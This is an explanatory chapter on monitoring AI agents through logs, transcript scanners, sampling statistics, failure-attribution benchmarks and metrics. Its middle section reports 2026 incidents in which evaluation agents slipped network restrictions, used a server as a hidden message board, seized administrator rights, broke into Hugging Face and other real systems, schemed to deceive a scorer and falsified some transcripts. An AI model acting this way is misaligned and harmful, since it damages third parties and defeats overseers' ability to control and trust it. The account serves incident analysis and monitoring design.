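Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for this work, which UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs and describes in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. It runs scanners, which are functions that take part of a transcript and return a result, such as "refused: yes". A scanner can be a simple text search or a model grader, and the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. Ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. Meridian Labs' *Custom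 Scanners* explains that a scanner can also examine single messages or events, so the shop could use one scanner to check each refund event and another to read whole conversations.

Docent uses both exact database queries and a language model that reads transcripts. In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a user asks a question and a coding agent writes a short program to answer it. One example program selects 100 transcripts with a query, asks a model to summarise the mistakes in each, and asks another model to group the summaries into five to ten categories. The user can inspect every query and prompt, and can require approval before a model reads anything.

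According to Transluce's documentation, the model receives the messages in a run by default, but not the metadata. If the shop stored order numbers and return statuses only as metadata, a grader with the default settings could not compare them. Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a real one. The shop should therefore have the model record what the agent checked in each run, rather than ask it whether the new prompt makes the agent less careful. The shop should then compare the totals itself.

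### What an empty sample can establish

Suppose an employee reads n randomly chosen runs and finds no unauthorised refund. If the share of bad runs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is about 0.3%. At 10,000 runs a day, that allows for up to 30 bad refunds a day, 30 times the shop's true rate. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the employee would need about 30,000 clean runs. Reading them at five minutes each would take her 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Since the shop's true rate is one in 10,000, she should expect to find about three bad refunds in 30,000 runs.

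The bound also holds only if she recognises every bad refund. If she notices only half of them, it doubles to 6/n. If the shop changed the prompt halfway through the month, a clean sample from the whole month is weak evidence about the new prompt, because only about half of the sampled runs used it.

### Estimating what a search missed

A model grader can read all 300,000 runs, but it will miss some cases. To estimate its recall, staff need two random samples, one of flagged runs and one of unflagged runs. If F is the number of flagged runs, a the share of these that are real cases, U the number of unflagged runs and m the share of these that are real cases, then

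recall ≈ Fa / (Fa + Um)

Suppose the grader flags 5,000 of a shop's 300,000 runs for falsely claiming that a return has arrived. Staff check 500 of the flagged runs and confirm 400, so about 4,000 of the flags are real. They also read 1,000 of the 295,000 unflagged runs and find five false claims, or 0.5%. At that rate, the grader missed about 1,475 cases, and its recall is 4,000/5,475, or 73%. With only five missed cases found, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 89%. Even so, 4,000 is probably too low a count of the runs with false claims.

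The method works much less well for unauthorised refunds. Suppose a search flags 200 of the month's runs, and staff confirm that 24 are bad. They then read 3,000 unflagged runs and find nothing. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the 299,800 unflagged runs could be bad, which is about 300 runs, so the search's recall could be anything from 7% to 100%.

Staff can get a tighter estimate by sampling only runs with a refund request, since only these can contain an unauthorised refund. The shop has about 90,000 such runs a month. If staff sampled 3,000 of them and found no missed cases, the upper bound would fall to about 90 missed cases and the lowest plausible recall would rise to 21%. Staff can also read a larger share of the runs that the grader almost flagged, as long as they weight the results. If they read one in four of these and find two unauthorised refunds, those two represent about eight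 in the whole group.

A second source of evidence may be more useful than reading more logs. If a stocktake shows that 20 refunded items never came back, and the log search had already flagged 15 of them, that suggests a recall of 75%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 91%. This estimate assumes that the search finds other cases as reliably as it finds these. A stocktake would not reveal a refund that the agent issued too early if the goods arrived later, so the search could miss all such refunds without lowering the estimate. Engineers can also plant known faults and count how many the search finds.

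### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once a search has found a bad run, an engineer needs to know what went wrong. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether language models could work this out from telemetry. They used five multi-agent applications, including one that queries databases and one that writes books. For each application, they ran five inputs without a fault, then repeated each input once with each of ten kinds of fault, such as a failed tool, a 15-second delay, a corrupted response or a safety check that passed a forbidden request. This produced 25 healthy traces and 250 faulty ones. They removed every sign that the faults were deliberate, then asked five models to rank the possible faults and name the component responsible.

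The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% of cases, and got both right in 22%. It also recognised 22 of the 25 healthy traces as healthy, but if it wrongly flagged the shop's runs at the same rate, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms a day.

Results varied greatly between faults. DeepSeek's top three answers included the right one for 24 of 25 failed tools, which leave an explicit error in the trace. They included it for only two of 25 loops, even though each loop contained at least three identical calls. A few lines of code could count those calls, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors to future work. The low overall score therefore shows only that a general-purpose model is unsuited to finding some of these faults, not that they are hard to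 find.

Bypassed safety checks are harder to identify because a false "pass" looks the same in the log as a genuine one. DeepSeek had the right answer in its top three for one in 25 such cases. The permission decision in run 7902 is ambiguous in the same way, because the word "allowed" doesn't show that the refund needed a return.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some models a healthy run of the same input for comparison. For one mid-sized model, this raised the share of cases with the right answer in the top three by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. It did not help with bypassed checks, since the healthy run also contained a "pass". Results for corrupted responses worsened by 5 to 15 points. A comparison can reveal a difference, but the model still has to identify which version is right.

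The traces were also long, with a median of about 108,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues wrote a compact version with one line for each span, giving its duration, output size, number of repeats and a short preview of the output. DeepSeek did about as well with the compact version as with the full traces, and the cost for all 275 traces fell from $16.45 to $1.91. For the shop, the preview would have to be long enough to include the order number.

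Other benchmarks test how well a method can identify which of the agent's own steps caused a failure. Who&When, from 2025, contains 184 failed runs from two systems of cooperating agents, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Each run has a label for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues (2025), provides human-annotated traces and a classification of errors.

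*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results on Who&When. A language model maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, looks for suspicious steps, and traces how each error spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12. Another agent misread it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method picked step 16, which matches the label. It might find the wrong note in run 7902 in the same way.

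The method found the exact step in 52.7% of runs and the responsible agent in 72.3%. Across three underlying models, seven other methods found the exact step in 14.7% to 43.5% of runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

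The advantage is smaller for an engineer who would read the surrounding steps anyway. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for the same underlying model asked to read the whole transcript.

Scores are much higher on a successor, Who&When Pro. *CatchBench* (2026) describes it as 12,326 failed runs into which researchers deliberately introduced errors. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time. But simply reading the transcript scored 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark, which suggests that the introduced errors are easier to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also reports misleading cues in Who&When Pro, so a method may score well without properly checking steps against each other. The lower score on the original benchmark is probably a better guide to natural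 failures, though it comes from only 184 runs.

Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used theirs to revise an agent's written instructions, and the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same process ran without the diagnoses.

### Testing a cause by running the agent again

A cause inferred from a trace is a hypothesis. The definition of a decisive error refers to a run that didn't happen, in which the agent got that step right. In the method of Deng and colleagues, a language model judges from the transcript whether that run would have succeeded. The judgement may be right, but nobody has tested it by rerunning the agent with the step corrected. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states in its title that such a test is needed.

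To try it on run 7902, an engineer could restore the agent's state just after call 4, including its context, memory, prompt, tools and model settings. She would correct the order number in the note from 1024 to 1042, change nothing else, and let the agent continue with a stand-in for the payment service. As a control, she would also restart the run with the wrong note. If she did each 20 times and the agent refunded the tablet in 19 of the control runs and none of the corrected ones, that would be strong evidence that the note caused the wrong refund.

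The test wouldn't explain why the agent wrote the wrong number. To find out, she would have to restart the run from a point before the note, repeatedly, until the mistake happened again. If it doesn't happen in 100 attempts, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% for its probability from that state, but the cause remains unknown.

Repetition is necessary because a model's output is partly random. Setting its "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token, may not remove the randomness. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their DeepSeek diagnoses at temperature zero, 48% of the first choices changed, although overall accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. Models they ran on their own machines gave fully reproducible results. Randomness also makes small effects hard to detect. If the agent refunded the wrong order in four of 20 control runs and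 one of 20 corrected runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The agent's surroundings may have changed as well. The provider may have withdrawn the model, and the warehouse's records now show that the tablet is missing. The engineer can feed the agent the tool results from the original run, but only for calls that it made then. If the corrected agent opens a different record or asks the customer a new question, somebody has to invent the answer, and the rest of the test depends partly on what they invent.

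There may also be more than one right answer. The decisive error is by definition the earliest mistake, which in run 7902 is the note. But the shop may find it easier to fix the incomplete refund rule than to stop a model from ever swapping digits.

Deng and colleagues list several methods that automate such tests. REFLECT and CausalFlow change individual steps or replay a run with a correction, and AgenTracer uses replays to produce training data for a model that diagnoses failures. For the shop, these tests are worth the effort mainly when a refund was large or a fault recurs.

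For the refund agent, the two kinds of judgement compare as follows.

| | Real-time monitoring | Retrospective analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The run so far: at call 17, a confirmed return for order 1042 and a refund request for order 1024 | The whole run, the warehouse's report 23 days later, and all the other runs the shop has kept |
| Delay | Milliseconds for a rule, seconds for a model grader; to prevent the payment in run 7902, a check had to act before 15:20:50 | Hours to weeks; too late to stop the refund, but staff may still recover the money |
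| Cost | Computing for every call it covers, plus a wait for customers if the check blocks | Computing and staff time for the runs the shop chooses to study; about 2,500 hours to read 30,000 by hand |
| Error tolerance | Low for blocking checks: a 1% false-alarm rate stops about 30 good refunds a day, and a miss can cost £600 | Higher: a false alarm costs about five minutes of reading, and a later search may find a case that the first one missed |
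| Kinds of question | Does this refund match a confirmed return? Should the agent stop now? | How often does the agent refund the wrong order? When did it start, what do the cases have in common, and would a new rule have caught them? |

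## What alerts and logs revealed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and were looking for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet, but some of its staff had seen agents get round that restriction as early as May.

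The incident is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline to the minute, Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its side, and outside researchers studied the agents' transcripts. From these accounts, we can work out what people knew at each point and what evidence was already in the logs but nobody had yet looked for.

People can fail to stop an agent because they get no signal, misunderstand the signal they get, or understand it and decide not to act. More instrumentation is the obvious remedy only when there is no signal.

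### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's agents fetched software packages from Artifactory, a server inside the research network. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's report does not mention anyone noticing the board in its first two weeks, so there was apparently no signal of it then.

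Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. The report describes no response, and agents were still sharing information through Artifactory a month later. The team may have understood what it had seen, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how important the board was. Apparently nobody acted on what the team saw, perhaps because the information never reached anyone with the authority to do so.

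On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to other machines to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

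Here the instrumentation had worked, and people had correctly identified the source of the activity. The failure was mainly in the decision. It was partly defensible, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe other computers, and a port sweep alone is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. A message board shared by separate runs was harder to explain as part of the test. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI's report first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July.

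The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. That outage, rather than a check on who had administrator rights, exposed almost nine days of unauthorised control. Had the agents sent less traffic, they might have kept that control for longer.

This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and reported it to Artifactory's developer. It allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

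OpenAI had only partly understood the signal of 5 July. Staff repaired a compromised server, but the wider problem was that agents on separate tasks were helping one another get around restrictions. A reviewer looking at one run at a time could easily miss that pattern.

### The break-in and the link to OpenAI

OpenAI's report mentions no alert between 5 July and 19 July. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July (all times are UTC), an agent got one of Hugging Face's production servers to return confidential settings. Credentials from Hugging Face were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. By 16:07, an agent was running its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. The agents' transcripts recorded much of this, but OpenAI's responders received no signal.

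Hugging Face did get alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and that a correlation between several alerts exposed the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, more than two days after the first data had leaked. It has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the response was slower that weekend, though the disclosure doesn't say how long it took anyone to respond to the first alert.

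OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The disclosure had described a swarm of agents, apparently built on a security-research tool, that worked from short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had dealt with agents attacking its own server less than two weeks earlier, and it did not connect the two incidents at the time. Although the resemblance seems obvious now, Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, and plenty of other people could have been running such agents.

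The next alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, when OpenAI's security tool detected unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

OpenAI's timeline shows that during the delay, by 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Before 16:00 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. The alert came early enough to prevent both, but the response did not, and so failed the timing condition for real-time monitoring.

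OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The software developer Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

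Either company would have found it harder to identify the incident from its own records alone. Hugging Face had logged hostile actions but did not know whose agents had carried them out, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had succeeded in breaking into Hugging Face. No trace identifier connected the two sets of records, so staff had to match them by credentials, a server address and an account name. They did so nine days after the first data leaked.

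### What only later analysis showed

OpenAI then used language models to search the agents' reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. In one of those runs, agents had also increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use. Some received a reward for it, which made the behaviour more likely.

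Late detection during training therefore carries a risk beyond the immediate damage, because a developer that trains a model on a run in which cheating succeeded may teach it to cheat. OpenAI believes that training had reinforced the use of improvised message boards, and that this probably made agents more likely to think of using Artifactory in July.

In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Staff who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

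OpenAI also found that trouble was much more likely on tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and many of them may be impossible. They accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI can identify these tasks before an evaluation, so it could use them to decide which runs to watch most closely.

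Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. They rebuilt these actions from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox, according to the passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The record runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

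noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of the recovered actions to 11 July and about 4,900 to the two days before. More than a quarter of the recovered actions therefore took place before the production server leaked anything. Much of this earlier activity was preparation elsewhere, so it probably left few traces in Hugging Face's own telemetry.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Failed attempts can be a useful early sign of an attack, which is one reason to record refused requests. But a large platform gets failed requests from strangers all day, so it is hard to recognise that thousands of them belong together. Even after the incident, Hugging Face needed language models to make that connection. Commercial models refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands, so its staff ran an open-weight model,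 which anybody can download, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

The most detailed study of the agents themselves came from METR and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

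Hugging Face, which had a record of the agents' actions, believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had no such check, so answers obtained by cheating would have passed, and the scores alone would not have exposed these agents.

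Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably the better one, because they could read what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. It still depends on records with several gaps:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them, and OpenAI supplied 20 exact times to check the method against.
- Many transcripts lacked small parts or ended early. After trying to trace 100 random messages back to the actions that wrote them, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board.
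- Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services.
- OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators received only transcripts selected for signs of the attack or contact with the board. These cannot show what the other agents were doing.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places. OpenAI replies that no falsification attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different copy from the one the investigators received. The investigators found only small-scale falsification, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

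The work was also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covers the analysis of the messages. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to use language models for most of the reading. One model missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist, the error Transluce warns of.

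OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit for Wijk and colleagues and supplied about 285 transcripts that matched a search for signs of the break-in. After two more visits and a much larger set of transcripts, they changed their findings and substantially revised their report. OpenAI set the dates they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

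### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards in ExploitGym to measure what the models could do. Some of its least restricted agents were therefore running where this monitoring was weakest.

Besides extending the monitoring, OpenAI has set deadlines for responding to alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on duty cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

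These rules address the failures of June and July. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July), though OpenAI does not say whether this slowed the response. Under the rules, the 27 June alert would probably have led to a pause, because staff could not have shown it was false. If the same limits had applied on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

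The remedies also include more sensors on individual machines, tools to shut down a whole type of evaluation at once, and a clearer list of who may order a pause. OpenAI is adding tripwires and automated probes, which can test whether the alerts work.

OpenAI claims that its current system would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because agents were back on the internet just over three days before the first data leaked, and OpenAI says they wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Preliminary tests on runs from the incident suggest that another OpenAI safeguard, a model that reviews risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

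But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what the agents had done. It revised the monitoring after the incident, so a good result on the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. OpenAI does not identify the activity that would have triggered the page, or say how many false pages the system would have sent in the same week. Wijk and colleagues could not check the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were outside the scope of their investigation.

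Paging staff would also not have been enough by itself. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders had an alert and knew about the message board, but the evaluation continued. The new rule that staff must pause when in doubt may matter more than the earlier page, if they follow it even when most pages turn out to be false alarms.

A fairer test would run the finished monitor on every evaluation from a period its designers had not studied. Staff who did not know the outcomes would then decide which alerts justified a pause.

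### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had identified all three incidents by the second day.

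In each incident, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Claude then broke into a real organisation's systems. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 runs instead, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

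1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4.2%

For a 95% chance, it would have had to read about 55,000. Searching for a specific sign, such as access to the internet, was far more practical. Anthropic does not estimate how many cases the search might have missed, so the three it found are a minimum.

The stored runs contained many signs of the incidents. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In another incident, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

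In the remaining case, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The public registry's security system removed the package, but the removal did not alert Anthropic or Irregular. Anthropic managed to reach two affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions. Outside detection had helped to expose OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic could not have relied on it.

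For Anthropic, the failure was the lack of any signal during the runs. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time, or carefully checking the network beforehand, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. In an environment that should have no internet access, it might have been enough to stop a run after any successful connection to an outside address. Such a rule should have few legitimate exceptions. But neither company knew that the connection existed, which may be why nobody was watching it.

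Anthropic points out that it found the incidents through a proactive review, whereas Hugging Face had already detected OpenAI's attack. The difference is real, but Anthropic began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The evidence from April had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before anyone looked for it.

### The Medicare portal and the length of the delays

OpenAI's agents also reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Faster detection could not have shortened the last ten or more days, when OpenAI already knew but had not told the government. The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI had no signal in June or had one that nobody followed up.

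The table compares the main signals. For the break-in, it counts delays from the first leak of data at 04:38 on 11 July.

| Signal | Delay | Source of discovery | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access, about 26 May | Two weeks after the first message | An internal team at OpenAI | Apparently not acted on |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | About a day or less after agents gained administrator rights | OpenAI's security tool | Evaluation continued |
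| Outage alert, 5 July | Nine days after agents gained administrator rights | A server that had stopped working | Importance of the message board not understood |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Five days after the first leak | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | OpenAI did not recognise its own agents |
| Identity alert, 19 July | Eight days after the first leak, though the alert concerned other activity | OpenAI's security tool | More than five hours before responders began stopping the runs |
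| Matching credentials, 20 July | Nine days after the first leak | Contact between the two companies | No earlier signal linked the two investigations |
| Anthropic's three incidents, 24 July | About three months after the earliest | A search of stored runs | No signal during the runs |
| Medicare portal, August | 44 to 74 days | Unclear | Unclear |

These cases are a poor sample for judging how often real-time monitoring works. If an alert stops an agent before it does any harm, the company may have nothing to disclose, and an intrusion that nobody finds cannot appear in the table. Even if the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents were a random sample, and alerts had prevented none of the four, monitoring could still be stopping up to 53% of such incidents (the 95% upper confidence bound).

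The incidents show that a company can have the relevant records, and even an alert, for weeks before it understands what its agents have been doing. But the cases come from only two companies, and the ones with detailed accounts all happened in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often a support agent or an office assistant goes wrong unnoticed. They also don't show whether one particular change, such as a 30-minute deadline, would have prevented the harm, because nobody can rerun the events of July with only that change.

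## Building metrics from events

A metric depends on which events someone counts and how they combine the counts, so two people can get very different numbers from the same day's events without either making an arithmetic error. In OpenAI's training run, for example, the same records showed a steady overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents and a rise in serious cases.

### Counters, gauges and histograms

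*Metric types*, part of the documentation for Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, describes the usual kinds of metric. A counter is a running total that can only rise, or return to zero when the program restarts. The shop could add one to a counter each time the payment service reports a refund. The number of refunds in an hour is the difference between two readings taken an hour apart. If the counter drops from 2,950 to 40, the program has restarted, and the monitoring software has to allow for this instead of reporting minus 2,910 refunds.

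A gauge is a metric that can rise or fall, such as the number of runs in progress. The harness can add one for each run-start event and subtract one for each outcome event. But if a crash destroys an outcome event, the gauge stays one too high. At about 300,000 runs a month, losing one outcome event in every 1,000 runs would leave the gauge about 300 too high after a month, when the true number is around seven. Periodically recounting the open runs from the events is safer.

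A histogram sorts measurements into ranges, called buckets, and keeps a count for each bucket and the total of all values. Run 7902 took 54 seconds, so it might add one to the bucket for 40 to 60 seconds and 54 to the total. The run's exact duration is then recorded only in its events.

The generative AI metrics that OpenTelemetry had defined by April 2026 are all histograms of token counts or durations. The recommended duration buckets double in width up to 81.92 seconds, so runs of two minutes and two hours would fall in the same final bucket. A team whose agents work for hours needs to add buckets for longer durations. Failed operations have an error type, so the team can compute an error rate, but the standard metric has no field for the tool's name. Unless the team adds one, a broken refund tool looks the same on the chart as a broken address lookup.

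Extra fields like this (labels or dimensions) determine how people can split a metric later. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends putting the same ones on every metric, including the agent, the task type and the model. But each combination of label values creates a separate series of numbers. Twenty tools, three prompt versions and two results make 120 series, which is easy to store, but a label for the run would add at least 10,000 more every day. The CNCF team warns that such identifiers can crash a metrics server. The shop should keep these identifiers in the events, and go back to the events when it needs a split nobody planned.

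### Numerators, denominators and time windows

Every rate needs a numerator, a denominator and a period of time. The shop's agent gets 1,000 tool errors a day. Suppose one day's errors occur in 400 runs, which belong to 200 customers because people whose first attempt fails tend to try again. The shop has 8,000 customers that day.

| Unit | Calculation | Error rate | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
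| Tool call | 1,000 / 200,000 | 0.5% | Judging how reliable the tools are |
| Run | 400 / 10,000 | 4% | Judging how often errors disrupt a case |
| Customer | 200 / 8,000 | 2.5% | Judging how many people are affected |

All three rates are correct, and a report that only says "the error rate is 2.5%" could mean any of them.

The denominator should normally include only cases where the event could have happened. The shop has one unauthorised refund in 10,000 runs, but only 3,000 of those runs contain a refund request, so the rate per request is one in 3,000. If a sale doubled the number of refund requests and the agent was as careful as before, the rate per run would double and the rate per request would stay the same. A monitor's precision and recall differ only in the denominator, since the numerator of both is the number of real problems it flagged.

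Short time windows make rates noisy. In five minutes, the shop's agent makes about 694 tool calls, with an average of 3.5 errors. Even if nothing changes and the errors are independent, about 18 of the day's 288 five-minute windows will have seven or more errors, enough to trigger an alert set at double the usual rate. A one-hour window would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would take longer to detect a real failure.

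The window also has to apply to the numerator and denominator in the same way. If the shop divides Tuesday's completed runs by Tuesday's started runs, a run that starts on Monday and finishes on Tuesday counts in Monday's denominator and Tuesday's numerator. This hardly matters when runs take a minute, but when they take a day, it could produce a completion rate above 100%.

### Why percentiles and ratios do not average

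The 95th percentile of a set of durations is the value that 95% of them do not exceed. Suppose one server handles 1,000 calls that each take a second, and another handles ten calls that each take a minute. Their 95th percentiles are 1 and 60 seconds, which average 30.5 seconds. But the 95th percentile of all 1,010 calls is one second, the duration of the 960th shortest call. Prometheus' *Histograms and summaries* calls averaged percentiles "statistically nonsensical". Weighting the average by the number of calls gives 1.6 seconds, which is also wrong.

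The pooled figure is correct, but it doesn't show that ten customers waited a minute. The 99th percentile doesn't show this either, because those ten are just under 1% of the total. The shop would have to look at the maximum or split the figures by server to notice them.

To get a pooled percentile without storing every duration, each server can keep a histogram with the same buckets as the others. The monitoring system then adds the counts bucket by bucket and finds which bucket contains the 960th call. The result is an estimate, because the histogram doesn't record where in the bucket the call lies. In an example from Prometheus, all requests take about 220 milliseconds. With narrow buckets, the estimated 95th percentile is 228 milliseconds. If the nearest boundaries were 200 and 300, the same kind of estimate would be 295.

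A sketch is a small summary of a large set of data, from which a program can estimate percentiles. Masson, Rim and Lee (2019), in *DDSketch*, set bucket boundaries that grow by a constant factor

γ = (1 + α)/(1 − α)

where α is the largest relative error they will accept. For an error of 1%, each boundary is about 2% above the last, and an estimate for a 60-second call would be between 59.4 and 60.6 seconds. Two sketches with the same γ merge by adding their counts. About 2,000 buckets cover everything from 80 microseconds to a year.

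Other sketches limit the error in rank instead, which can make their estimates much less accurate for slow calls. Masson and colleagues, who worked at Datadog, a monitoring company that uses their method, examined two million web response times. A sketch accurate to half a percentage point of rank could put the 99th percentile of those times anywhere from 2 to 20 seconds. Some newer rank-based sketches become more precise towards the slow end. *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors* (Domes and Veselý, 2025) refines one that is already available in the open-source Apache DataSketches library.

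Ratios cause a similar problem. Suppose 300 of the shop's 3,000 refund requests and 700 of its 197,000 other calls return an error. The error rates are 10% and about 0.4%, which average 5.2%, but the rate for all calls is 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%. Averaging the two rates gives each group equal weight, while dividing total errors by total calls gives each call equal weight. Either can be reasonable, but predicting tomorrow's errors requires the rate for all calls. It is therefore best to store numerators and denominators separately and divide last.

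### From the success of steps to the success of runs

If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the usual calculation gives the run a success rate of 0.99²⁰, or 82%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the run succeeds only if every step does. If the run needs all 20 steps but they aren't independent, its success rate could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors occur in the same run, to 99%, if all 20 steps always fail in the same runs. If the agent can recover from errors, the rate could be higher still.

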